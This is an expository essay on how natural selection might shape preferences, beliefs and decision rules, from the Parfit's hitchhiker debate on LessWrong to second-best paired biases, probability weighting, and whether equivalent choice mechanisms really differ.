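*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (SilasBarta, 2010), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, extended the hitchhiker problem to natural selection. In this version, a perfect predictor called Omega finds the traveller and rescues him only if it predicts that he will afterwards pay one cent. They never speak, so the traveller makes no promise. SilasBarta uses the term "Parfitian filter" for any situation that only certain kinds of mind can survive. He argues that parenthood is one, with natural selection in the role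 of Omega. Parents who care for their children exist because their ancestors did the same, just as the traveller is alive to pay because he is the kind of person who pays.

SilasBarta then compares two explanations of why parents make sacrifices. In one, their utility function gives positive weight to both themselves and their children. In the other, it gives weight only to themselves, but they are limited to decision theories that can survive natural selection. Such theories take into account "subjunctive acausal means-end links", a term from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* for links between a choice and a goal that the choice does not cause. For example, the traveller's payment doesn't cause his rescue, but he would not have been rescued if he were someone who would refuse to pay.

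Evidential reasoning alone would not make either of them pay. A traveller who is already home knows he was rescued, and a parent knows that it exists, so their choices give them no new evidence about either fact. To pay, they need a rule that rates whole policies by their expected results as judged before the driver decided, or before selection acted. A traveller with such a rule compares q(L − c) with (1 − q)L even after he gets home, and pays if the first is larger.

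SilasBarta prefers the self-regarding explanation, that the traveller's decision theory survived the filter, because it is simpler. In SilasBarta's view, both explanations already assume that the traveller survived the filter, but the other one also assumes that he values Omega's welfare.

The most persistent critic in the comments, a user called Perplexed, preferred to assume that evolution gave people roughly standard decision theory and then adjusted their utilities. Perplexed's hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver judges from his body language that he probably means it. The hitchhiker then pays because breaking the promise would be worse for him than losing the money. This is very close to Frank's account. Perplexed thought that parents "clearly include their children's welfare in their own utility functions", and that an explanation using both utilities and constraints on decision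 theory had one more kind of entity than it needed.

Perplexed also asked how anyone could discover the constraints, and how much weight the rule should give to acausal links. SilasBarta replied that the exact weight was beyond the scope of the post. Another commenter complained that "non-zero" covers a broad range of theories. Together, the two commenters' points amount to an objection that SilasBarta has moved the complexity from the utility function to the decision theory.

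### Can simplicity decide?

The objection is right about the comparison as SilasBarta states it. "A decision theory capable of surviving natural selection" describes many possible rules. We can say just as briefly that parents maximise expected utility with a utility function capable of surviving natural selection, and this adds no assumption either. A fair comparison has to describe both mechanisms in enough detail to predict what a parent will do. The preference account then needs a weight on the child's welfare, while the decision-theory account needs a rule for rating policies, a description of the filter, and a way to decide which ancestors' choices count as the same choice as the parent's.

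SilasBarta has a better argument when several behaviours are in question. A theorist who relies on preferences may need one term for children, another for promises and a third for loyalty to accomplices, whereas a single rule might cover all three. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) similarly concedes that egoism could be more parsimonious if it explained all human behaviour by self-interest. The single rule has this advantage only if it predicts the behaviours. It would have to explain, for instance, why parents do more for their children than for their nephews, which relatedness explains directly.

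Simplicity can therefore favour an account that explains many behaviours without adjustment, but it can't show which account explains a single act. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is another reason not to rely on simplicity, since reversing both an agent's preferences and its planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A mechanism that an observer can describe briefly may also be hard for evolution to build. One commenter suggested that evolution, being short-sighted, had made a quick change to the utility function instead of improving the decision theory.

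### Where the two agents act differently

SilasBarta calls the two explanations of the traveller "observationally equivalent", which is true in the original case but not in every variation of it. We can compare two travellers who have just arrived home, one whose guilt at breaking a promise is worth 15 and one who is a policy reasoner and wants only his own fitness.

| Situation | Guilt-prone traveller | Policy reasoner |
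|---|---|---|
| He promised 10, and the driver judges people correctly 90% of the time | Pays | Pays |
| He promised 10, but the driver tossed a coin to decide whether to stop | Pays | Keeps the money |
| He promised 50, and the driver judges people correctly 90% of the time | Keeps the money | Pays |
| He promised nothing, but the driver stopped because he judged that the traveller would give him 10 | Keeps the money | Pays |

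The two travellers behave differently when a coin toss decides the rescue. The guilt-prone traveller still pays because he promised to, but the policy reasoner doesn't, because his chance of rescue was the same whether or not he was going to pay. The policy reasoner would also pay if he had settled on paying when drivers could tell what he would do, and never reconsidered. An inherited principle may well be fixed in this way.

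Perplexed took the fact that people break promises when the stakes are high as evidence that promise-keeping is a finite preference. But the policy reasoner also has a limit, which is about 89 units with a driver who is right 90% of the time. The two travellers differ in where the limit lies and whether it moves when the driver's judgement improves.

A theorist could still save the guilt account by supposing that the traveller feels guilty only towards drivers who could read him, and feels worse when more is at stake. But each addition complicates the utility function. Simplicity is a legitimate reason to prefer the policy-reasoning account here, because that account predicted the pattern in advance.

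Parental care looks different from the traveller's payment. A commenter on SilasBarta's post pointed out that nobody examines the parent beforehand, and that the child who receives the care is not the one who gave the parent its life. SilasBarta replied that selection only needs to have the same effect as Omega. But being disposed to pay helps the traveller only if the driver can detect that disposition, whereas a parent's care keeps its child alive whether or not anyone can predict it. The care benefits the parent's genes through ordinary causation, and a parent that values its child needs no unusual decision theory to provide it.

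The same commenter proposed a test using "Nomega", a predictor that never gave the traveller a lift. A traveller who valued such predictors would give Nomega money, but one who was only repaying a rescue would not. By analogy, a parent who makes sacrifices that its own parents never made seems to value its child. SilasBarta agreed about the first such parent in a species and attributed its behaviour to a random change in psychology. He thought his explanation still applied to that parent's descendants.

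The commenter later came to agree with SilasBarta, because some adults don't want children but care for them once they have them. This is weak evidence, since a utility function can give weight to the welfare of existing children without giving weight to having them. Perplexed had already pointed out that a birth changes the state of the world and need not change the parent's utilities.

A more demanding test is how a parent treats a child it knows is infertile. Neglecting such children would not have reduced the number of a lineage's descendants, so a self-regarding parent that rated policies by their effect on its own existence would stop making sacrifices once it learned of the infertility. A parent that valued its child's welfare would continue, as many human parents do. SilasBarta could answer that the inherited rule is too coarse to make an exception for infertile children. But if parents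 following the rule look after their children whatever they learn, the rule no longer predicts anything that a preference for the children's welfare does not.

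## What happens when preferences and the rest of the mechanism evolve together?

Selection acts on what an agent does, which depends on its whole choice mechanism. A flaw in one part of the mechanism may do no harm if a flaw in another part offsets it. Models that let only preferences vary, or only choice principles, leave out this possibility.

Suppose an animal can chase prey. A catch brings a benefit b and the chase costs c, both measured in fitness, so if the chance of a catch is p, the chase pays when p · b > c. One animal feels the cost as twice what it really is, and also thinks a catch is twice as likely as it really is. It gives chase when 2p · b > 2c, which is the same condition, so it always chooses correctly. (This works only if p never exceeds one half, since the animal can't believe in a chance above 1.)

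Let b be 10 and c be 2, and let p be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

| Animal | Gives chase when p exceeds | Average gain in fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about both | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Doubles the cost and the chance | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Doubles only the cost | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Doubles only the chance | 0.1 | 0.8 |

An animal with both errors loses fitness if a mutation corrects only one. The felt cost is part of its preferences, and the estimated chance is part of its beliefs. The choice principle is expected utility maximisation in every row.

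### Paired errors and sexual reproduction

The first two animals in the table are equally fit, so selection favours neither. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, showed that a pair of errors can be stable even against a fitter type if inheritance is sexual. He called such a pair a second-best adaptation, meaning that changing either trait alone lowers fitness, although changing both could raise it.

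*Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour* (Dobbs and Molho, 2002) recounts his own example, which combines laziness with an inflated view of one's own ability. Laziness alone makes a person work too little, while overestimating their ability alone makes them work too hard, because effort seems to bring a higher return than it does. A person with both traits works roughly the right amount. Here too, one error is in the preferences (laziness) and the other is in the beliefs (overestimated ability).

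To see what sexual reproduction adds, suppose every animal in a population doubles the cost of a chase but multiplies the chance of a catch by only 1.8. These animals give chase when p exceeds 0.222 and gain 0.895 on average, slightly less than the 0.9 that an accurate animal gains. If they reproduced asexually, an accurate mutant's descendants would also be accurate and would eventually take over.

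With sexual reproduction, a rare accurate mutant almost always mates with a resident. If each trait is equally likely to come from either parent, only a quarter of their young are accurate about both cost and chance. Another quarter have both errors, and half have just one and gain an average of 0.5 or 0.82. The mutant's advantage is too small to make up for having so few fully accurate young.

Dobbs and Molho work out how large the advantage would have to be, assuming that the number of young depends only on the mother's type. Let k be the number of young that a resident mother has and K the number that an accurate mother has. While accurate animals are rare, a quarter of the young of accurate mothers are accurate, and so are a quarter of the young that resident mothers have with accurate fathers. The accurate type therefore becomes more common only if

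(K + k)/4 > k,

or K > 3k. A paired error is stable if it is fitter than both types with a single error and more than a third as fit as the accurate type.

With more traits, the full combination is even less likely to reach the next generation. Dobbs and Molho show that a mutant differing from the residents in three traits must be more than seven times as fit as they are, and one differing in four traits must be more than 15 times as fit. In one of their examples, the fittest of eight types has high ability, little patience and little aversion to effort, with a fitness of 2.32. A population with the opposite of all three traits is stable under random mating, even though its fitness of 1.63 is only the third highest.

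Accurate mutants do better if they tend to mate with their own kind. If a share 1 − γ of them do so and the rest mate at random, residents with paired errors can keep them out only if the residents' fitness is more than (4 − 3γ)/(4 − γ) times that of the mutants. This threshold is about 71% when half the mutants mate with their own kind. In the hunting example the residents are 99.5% as fit as the mutants, so the mutants could spread only if about 99% of them mated with one another.

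Both errors in a pair can also be preferences. Dobbs and Molho describe agents who keep only half of what they produce. Altruism makes these agents work harder, because they also value what others receive, while laziness makes them work less. The fittest type is a hard-working egoist, with a fitness of 1.063. A lazy altruist has a fitness of 1.060, and changing either trait alone lowers it, to 1.056 for a hard-working altruist or 1.043 for a lazy egoist, so a population of lazy altruists is stable.

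### Errors that shrink in small steps

In these examples each trait has only two possible values. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2018), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, ask what happens when biases can be of any strength. They study two biases that affect barter. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a good more highly once one owns it. The other bias, which they call cursedness, is a failure to consider what a partner's willingness to trade reveals about the partner's good. It leads to the "winner's curse", in which people overpay because they ignore why others let them win.

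Suppose two traders each own a good worth between 1 and 5 to its owner, with all values equally likely. Only the owner knows the value, and each good is worth 1.5 times as much to the other trader. In equilibrium, unbiased traders offer goods worth up to 3. These goods are worth 2 on average to their owners, and so 3 to the trader who receives them. A fully cursed trader instead expects to receive a good of average value among all goods, which would be worth 4.5 to it, so it offers goods worth up to 4.5. If it also overvalues its own good by half, it thinks a good worth 3 is worth 4.5, so it offers only goods worth up to 3, as unbiased traders do.

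| Trader | Offers goods worth up to | Average gain with an unbiased partner |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 0.25 |
| Cursed, overvalues its own good | 3 | 0.25 |
| Cursed only | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| Overvalues its own good only | 2 | 0.19 |

If the gains from trade vary, overvaluing every good by half no longer works. A fully cursed trader must instead value a good worth x at 6x/(1 + x), which triples the value of the worst goods and leaves the best unchanged. Frenkel and colleagues allow such distortions and find one that matches each degree of cursedness.

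Cursedness is a mistaken belief, and all the traders choose best replies to their beliefs. The endowment effect is harder to classify as a belief or a preference. Frenkel and colleagues describe it as a mistaken belief about what the good is worth, but a real preference for one's own possessions would lead to the same trades.

Biases that cancel in barter may still cause losses elsewhere. Frenkel and colleagues therefore suppose that agents occasionally play other games in which each bias is costly. Under the standard replicator dynamics, unbiased agents take over as soon as a few appear. They also study "hybrid-replicator" dynamics, in which some newcomers take each bias from a different member of the population. This could happen through sexual reproduction, or because people learn different things from different mentors. The unbiased type is then diluted, as in Waldman's model.

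The protection is only temporary, as a small addition to the hunting example shows. Suppose that doubling either the felt cost or the chance also reduces an animal's gain from other activities by 0.001, and that this loss grows with the square of the error. Correcting the felt cost completely would still lower the animal's hunting gain by 0.1. But a mutation that multiplies the felt cost by 1.99 instead of 2 gains about 0.00002 in other activities and loses only about 0.00001 in hunting. A slightly more accurate estimate of the chance is then an improvement too, so both errors can gradually shrink.

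Frenkel and colleagues find the same pattern in barter. The population quickly reaches a state in which the two biases roughly offset each other, then drifts slowly towards having neither. Losing both takes a number of successful mutations at least proportional to 1/p, where p is now the share of encounters in which the biases are harmful. Such paired errors may therefore be common in living species even if they would eventually disappear.

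### Why agents want things other than offspring

If only descendants count for selection, it is puzzling that people also want food and sex for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that these wants correct for mistakes in how agents process information.

In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as an opportunity to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It doesn't know these probabilities but receives a signal about each, and it has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is more reliable than the other. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and y from the act of accepting. It maximises expected utility, so it accepts when

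y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0.

If y is zero, the agent values only success. The value of y that makes success most likely depends on the cases where the agent is close to indifferent, because a small bonus doesn't change its other choices. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that at the best y, the true difference p − q averages zero across the cases where the agent estimates it to be −y. Valuing only success is therefore best if and only if p and q are equal on average when the agent thinks they are equal.

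In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q by t, p exceeds q by 1/6 + t/2 on average. This average is zero when t is −1/3, so the best bonus for eating is 1/3. An agent succeeds 50% of the time without this bonus and 52.5% of the time with it. An agent that knew q and valued only success would succeed 55.6% of the time.

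The bonus can be useful even for an act that the agent already overrates. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage of accepting at t, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5t. If its estimates average 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the agent overestimates it on average. But when the agent thinks the options are equal, accepting is better by 0.1 on average, and the best bonus is 0.2.

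For a given constant term in this formula, the best bonus is larger when the agent's estimates contain less information about the truth. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, since people are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a better rule for forming beliefs from signals could remove the need for a bonus in one situation but not in many different ones. They also think preferences are easier to evolve than beliefs. Selection can make animals like carrots a little more or less without their knowing why carrots are good for them, whereas giving them inborn knowledge of vitamin A would be far more complicated. The result still depends on agents being limited in how well they process signals, because an agent that could process every signal correctly would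 do best by caring only about offspring.

The same reasoning can produce a preference that depends on the menu. Suppose an animal judges the dangers of a hunt well but is bad at judging whether it can safely skip a meal. A strong taste for meat would make it hunt when it shouldn't, and a weak one would make it leave food that it needs. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it can do better with a moderate taste for meat and a dislike of leaving visible food uneaten. The dislike affects its choice when the food is in front of it but not when it is deciding whether to hunt. Like regret, this dislike makes utility depend on an option the agent didn't take. Here it makes up for poor beliefs, and the choice principle is still expected utility maximisation.

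Preferences can also make up for a flaw in how an agent chooses. In Robson and Samuelson (2011), *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, utility has an upper and a lower limit, and agents may pick the wrong option when two utilities are very close. A utility function that rises steeply over the outcomes an agent usually compares then prevents more mistakes than one that rises evenly.

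For example, suppose an agent can reliably tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by at least 0.01. If its utility rises evenly from 0 to 1 as fitness goes from 0 to 100, it can detect a difference of 1 unit of fitness. If most of its decisions involve outcomes between 40 and 60, it does better with a utility that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over that range, because it can then detect a difference of 0.25 units there. It becomes less accurate outside that range, but it seldom has to choose there. The preference is adapted to a flaw in how the agent applies its choice principle.

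### Distorted probabilities and distorted values

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes two departures from expected value maximisation. People value gains and losses relative to where they started, and each additional unit matters less than the one before. They also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In *Second-best probability weighting*, Herold and Netzer (2023) argue that the second departure may compensate for the first.

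A gamble that brings a gain of 9 units of fitness or a loss of 1 breaks even when the chance of a gain is 10%. An agent that values gains and losses at their square roots compares 3 with 1, so if it knows the true odds, it won't accept until the chance reaches 25%. But if it treats 10% as 25%, it will start accepting at the break-even point.

An agent offered a gain of x with probability p and a loss of y otherwise should accept when the odds of a gain, p/(1 − p), are at least y/x. If it values outcomes with the function v, it accepts when the odds it perceives are at least v(y)/v(x). With square-root values, this ratio is the square root of y/x, so the agent always chooses correctly if it perceives the square root of the true odds. It then treats 10% as 25% and 90% as 75%, as prospect theory predicts. Herold and Netzer prove that an exact correction is possible only if the agent values gains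 and losses by a power function with the same exponent for both.

For other value functions that treat gains and losses alike, the best distortion still exaggerates small chances and understates large ones. When a gain is unlikely, it has to be much larger than the loss for the gamble to break even, and the value function shrinks the larger amount more. If losses also count for more than equal gains, the best correction is a form of optimism. For example, if the square-root agent gives losses 1.5 times as much weight as gains, it should treat an even chance of a gain as 60%.

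These results are for gambles with one gain and one loss. In *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best* (2011), an earlier version, Herold and Netzer prove that with more outcomes no distortion of the probabilities alone can correct the errors completely. But the remaining loss can be small. In their simulations with two gains and two losses, an agent with square-root values and the best weighting of the type they tested achieved an average fitness of 0.2707, out of a maximum of 0.2714. They also show that if the distortion may depend on the size of the gains and losses, the correction can always be perfect. The agent then makes the same choices as an accurate agent that maximises its expected fitness.

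The value function is a preference in this model. The distorted probabilities are mistaken beliefs if the agent misjudges the odds, but part of its choice principle if it knows the odds and weights them differently when it chooses. Either way, teaching the agent to use the true odds would make it worse off unless its values changed too. For example, the square-root agent would start to refuse favourable gambles to win 9 or lose 1 when the chance of winning was between 10% and 25%.

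If the explanation is right, people whose values are more distorted should also distort probabilities more. Using published estimates for 45 countries, Herold and Netzer found a correlation between the two distortions of about 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses. They call this promising, but the correlation for losses is practically zero. They also compared countries, while the prediction is about individuals.

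Herold and Netzer take the value function as given and let only the weighting adapt, so their model doesn't show that the two would evolve together. They defend this by arguing that evolution often builds on what is already there. They cite a 2011 model by Jeffrey Ely in which a complex species accumulates "kludges", small changes that work around a design flaw without removing it. The species can remain imperfect forever, even without sexual reproduction, because small fixes are much more likely to occur than a complete redesign. In 2021, Netzer and co-authors showed that distorted values and extra attention to rare events can be jointly optimal for an agent with limited perception. Whether such an agent behaves as prospect theory predicts depends on how well it understands the risk.

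### Simulated creatures that evolve and learn

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman studied a similar question by simulation. They let both parts of a mechanism evolve in creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the creature's situation as good or bad and stayed the same for life. The action network chose the creature's movements, and learning changed this network during the creature's life so that actions followed by a better rating became more likely. The evaluation network corresponds to preferences, and the action network combines beliefs and choice principle.

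The creatures received no outside feedback about what was good for them, so useful ratings could arise only through selection. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived better than those that could do only one. Ackley and Littman also observed an effect they called shielding. When creatures inherited actions that already worked well, selection against poor ratings weakened, and the evaluation network could deteriorate without much harm. A creature's preferences could therefore become a poor guide to its fitness while its behaviour remained well adapted.

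Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg separated the two parts more strictly in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They kept the learning method fixed and searched for the reward that led the learner to the highest fitness. In one experiment, fitness was the amount of food eaten, and food reappeared in a new place after each meal. A learner rewarded only for eating did worse than one also rewarded for visiting places it had not been recently. The extra reward made up for the learner's inability to work out where to search. As in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the best preference depended on the limits of the rest of the mechanism.

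Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan followed the same approach in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022). They gave agents a reward that also depended on how an outcome compared with their expectations and with a standard they aspired to. In many environments these agents learned faster and performed better than agents rewarded only for the task, although they were less satisfied by their own measure of reward. The comparisons helped by encouraging the agents to keep exploring, but did harm when the standard was too high.

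## What does it mean for evolution to select one of two equivalent mechanisms?

A bird that values low regret and follows maximin makes the same choices as a bird that values food and follows minimax regret. If a population contains both kinds, their choices bring them the same number of offspring, but one kind may become more common. We learn something about the evolution of preferences from this only if the two kinds of bird really differ and the difference helped one of them spread.

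### Do equivalent mechanisms differ?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) attributes three claims to them: economists should test their theories only against people's choices; the content of a theory is only what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. This is a form of behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only ways of describing behaviour. On this view, the two birds have the same mechanism, which we have summarised in two ways.

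Econlib (2006), an economics website, objected that economists can't dismiss psychologists' results as psychology when those results test economists' own assumptions about subjective probabilities. It found Gul and Pesendorfer more convincing on brain science. They point out that drug addicts might choose consistently enough to fit some utility function. This wouldn't show that addicts' brains have no separate systems, because a utility function that fits an agent's choices doesn't describe how its brain works. *How mindless is standard economics really?* (Schipper, 2009) argues that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

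Dietrich and List defend the opposite view, which they call mentalism. It is a form of realism that treats preferences and beliefs as real states of the agent, although nobody observes them directly. They compare these states to electrons, which physicists detect by their trails in a cloud chamber. They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. Speech, physiology and brain activity may one day add to the evidence and support claims that choices alone could not.

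The philosopher Daniel Hausman put the realist view more strongly in 1998. According to Dietrich and List, he thinks the states in economic theories belong to everyday reality, like tables and chairs, because utilities and probabilities play almost the same role as ordinary desires and beliefs. Dietrich and List agree that the states are real but think that convincing a sceptic takes a further argument. They argue that we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories are committed to. This is a good reason to believe that agents have preferences of some kind, but it helps less with the two birds, because if both accounts explain the choices equally well, neither is the best theory.

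Realists don't have to treat every difference between two descriptions as a real one. Suppose one theorist assigns utilities of 9, 4.5 and 1 to 9, 4.5 and 1 units of food, and another doubles each utility and adds one, giving 19, 10 and 3. An expected utility maximiser makes the same choices with either set. As Dietrich and List note, most economists think there is no fact about which of two such functions is correct. Cases are harder when the descriptions attribute different steps or parts to the agent.

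Mistakes are one reason to attribute inner states to animals. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, describe a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken. The search makes sense if the dog wrongly believes the bone is still there, and they argue that we need such beliefs to explain how a rational agent can fail. However, a dog that maximises expected utility and a dog that follows maximin can both hold this false belief, so the argument supports realism about beliefs but does not show which choice principle the dog follows.

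*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses, which define an agent's mental states by what they do, reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. This is a problem for realists who are also functionalists, because two mechanisms with the same inputs and outputs would then be the same. A functionalist could reply that what a state does includes what happens when another part of the mechanism changes. Suppose something makes both birds maximise expected utility with a precise belief. The bird that stores its concern with regret among its preferences keeps that concern, while the other bird loses it along with minimax regret. The two still choose alike, but a later return to maximin would reveal the difference. Biologists could investigate the distinction between preferences and choice principles in this sense, because mutations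 also change some parts of an organism and leave others alone.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

The same problem arises for beliefs. Representation theorems such as Savage's show which preferences fit an agent who maximises expected utility with probabilistic beliefs. But Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

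*Realism and representations in decision theory* lists several ways to transform a probability p into another measure of belief, such as 9p + 1. On this scale, an impossible event scores 1 and a certain one scores 10. A bird that assumes even odds gives "rich" and "poor" 5.5 each, for a total of 11, which is higher than the score for certainty. The bird will still make the same choices as before if it also changes its rule, so that it multiplies each yield by its belief score, adds the results and subtracts the sum of the yields.

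For the risky patch, this gives 5.5 × 9 + 5.5 × 1 − 10 = 45, and for the safe patch 5.5 × 4.5 + 5.5 × 4.5 − 9 = 40.5. Both results are nine times the expected yield, so the patches are always ranked in the same order as by expected yield. Another transformation is 10 to the power p, which gives an even chance a score of about 3.16. A bird with these beliefs would have to take the logarithm of each score before using it as a weight.

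In these examples, belief and choice principle change together while utility stays the same. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems cannot tell us what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are. A realist who says that the bird has probabilities therefore needs another reason for saying so, such as the simplicity of the description or evidence about how the bird stores its beliefs.

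### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. He described a toy in which balls fall through several layers of holes. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, fit through every layer. Shaking the toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects for small size, since a small red ball would also reach the bottom. Evolution selects for a trait only if having it causes greater reproductive success.

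*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* describes a similar situation in animal contests. Whether an animal should fight depends on the value of the resource, the cost of losing and the chance of winning. Changing any one of these in the animal's mechanism can produce the same decision. If the value and the cost are equal, an accurate animal fights when its chance of winning is above 0.5. Its opponents may learn to exploit it, and selection may then favour animals that fight when the chance is above 0.4.

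A mutation that makes an animal overvalue the resource by half has this effect, because 0.4 × 1.5 equals 0.6 × 1. A mutation that makes it overestimate the odds of winning by half has the same effect. If the mutation for overvaluing happens to arise first and spreads, there has been selection of a preference, but selection for a readiness to fight, which the mistaken belief would have produced equally well.

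One of two equivalent mechanisms can take over without any selection between them. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio between equally fit types stays constant, but in a finite population the ratio drifts by chance until only one type is left. A mechanism that starts with 30% of the population has a 30% chance of being that one.

Selection can favour one of two equivalent mechanisms over the other only if they differ in some way besides the choices they share. They may produce different behaviour in other situations, use different amounts of resources, look different to other agents, or mutate into different variants.

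### Different acts in other situations

Two mechanisms that agree in most of the situations an animal meets may disagree in the rest. If they do, animals with different mechanisms differ in fitness, and the mechanism itself can cause the difference. This gives biologists one reason to model mechanisms as well as behaviour. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, point out that biologists who leave psychological mechanisms such as learning out of a model assume that these mechanisms never prevent an animal from behaving in the best way.

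Probability matching shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose option A yields food 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, most animals choose A about 70% of the time. They therefore find food on about 58% of their attempts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas always choosing A would yield food on 70%. Matching may be a by-product of a learning rule that does well across the environments in which it evolved. If so, a biologist who looked only at this choice would wrongly conclude that selection had favoured matching itself.

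Galeazzi and Franke (2015) give an example in which all agents follow maximin expected utility and inherit a preference for either fitness or low regret. The two preferences lead to different choices only when beliefs are imprecise. In one version of the model, agents treat every belief as possible in 1% of their random two-act games, which is enough to make the preference for low regret the only evolutionarily stable one.

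Regret-valuing agents earn about 2.6% more than fitness-valuing ones in games without a precise belief, but only one game in a hundred is of this kind. Their overall advantage is therefore about 0.026%, and if they started as half the population, they would need about 18,000 generations to reach 99%. There is still selection for the regret preference, because the two preferences are equivalent in only 99% of the games, and regret-valuing agents choose better acts in the rest.

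### Different running costs

Mechanisms can also use different amounts of time and energy to reach the same decision. If an agent has a precise belief, minimising expected regret leads to the same act as maximising expected utility but takes more work. With ten acts and ten states, an agent that minimises regret needs 90 more comparisons to find the best payoff in each state, and 100 subtractions to calculate the regrets. If this extra work reduced fitness at all, selection would favour agents that skipped it.

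In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz uses resource demands of this kind to explain why some animals have beliefs and goals. A purely reflexive animal responds directly to what it perceives. An animal that first forms a representation of its situation is usually slower and needs more attention. But the reflexive animal may need a very large table of responses, because many different perceptions call for the same act and each needs its own entry.

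Schulz gives the example of an ape deciding which coalition to join. A reflexive ape needs a separate response for each way each coalition might make an offer, such as a hand gesture or an eye movement. With ten kinds of attractive coalition and ten ways of making an offer, it needs 100 responses. An ape that first represents "attractive coalition" and "offer" needs ten links to each representation and one from their combination to the act of joining, or 21 in total. Schulz argues that also representing goals lets an animal compute its response instead of looking it up in a table.

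In Schulz's account, representation evolved because it lets animals "do the same things better" rather than do new things. He thinks it is advantageous when the right act depends on many perceptions, when the animal can compute its response fairly easily, and when the environment changes often. Great apes meet all three conditions, since their groups' membership changes and they can often judge a coalition by its size and their own rank.

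The last of these conditions, a changing environment, affects how the apes behave as well as the resources each mechanism uses. If one kind of coalition stops being attractive, the reflexive ape has to change ten responses and the other ape only one link. The reflexive ape will therefore make bad choices for longer, so the two apes will act differently while they adjust. In a comment on Schulz's account, Bill Skaggs suggested that representation may instead have begun because an internal daily rhythm is more reliable than light. That would also be a difference in behaviour, because an animal that relied on light alone would respond wrongly when something blocked it.

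Shannon Spaulding asked Schulz whether some decisions are possible only for animals that represent their options. Schulz agreed that some causal decisions are hard to make by reflex, but he thinks a reflexive animal that learned quickly enough could imitate them. Selection could then favour representation purely for its efficiency, and it would also favour any other mechanism that made the same choices as efficiently.

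### Different visibility to others

A mechanism may produce outward signs as well as choices. The guilt-prone traveller in Parfit's desert and a traveller who pays on principle may both pay whenever they reach home. But if guilt causes blushing, drivers may recognise the guilt-prone traveller 90% of the time and the principled one only 60% of the time. With the same stakes as before, the guilt-prone traveller averages 81 and the principled one 54.

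The two travellers would act the same way in any given situation. Their fitness differs because drivers put them in different situations, taking one home more often than the other. Selection favours travellers whom drivers can recognise as people who will pay. A principle with an equally reliable outward sign would do as well as guilt, while guilt that nobody could see would lose its advantage. To explain why guilt evolved instead of the principle, a biologist would therefore need evidence about how each affects the face, the voice or the time taken to decide.

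### Different effects of mutation

Even if two mechanisms lead to the same acts, require the same resources and look the same, their carriers may have different descendants. Galeazzi and Franke added mutation to their model to study this. Each agent now inherits a belief as well as a preference. The belief is either precise (even odds) or imprecise (everything is possible), and mutation can change the belief or the preference.

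The 2015 paper also included altruistic and competitive preferences. Without mutation, the final mix depended on where the population started, but with a small mutation rate, almost every starting point led to the same mix. *Smart Representations* reports the following shares for the four types that value fitness or low regret. The predicted shares come from the calculation below.

| Preference | Belief | Chooses like | Share in simulation | Predicted share |
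|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Imprecise | Minimax regret | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Low regret | Precise | Expected utility at even odds | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| Fitness | Precise | Expected utility at even odds | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Fitness | Imprecise | Maximin | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Agents that follow maximin on fitness are rare because they choose worse acts. The other three types make the same choices in two-act games, except when there are ties, yet one of them is about 38% more common than each of the others.

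Suppose the three successful types have exactly the same fitness. A mutation in belief turns a regret-valuing agent with an imprecise belief into one with a precise belief. A mutation in preference then makes that agent fitness-valuing. The three types form a chain, and getting from one end to the other without passing through the unfit type takes two mutations. Both traits can mutate in the same offspring, but at a rate of 0.001 per trait this happens only once in a million births.

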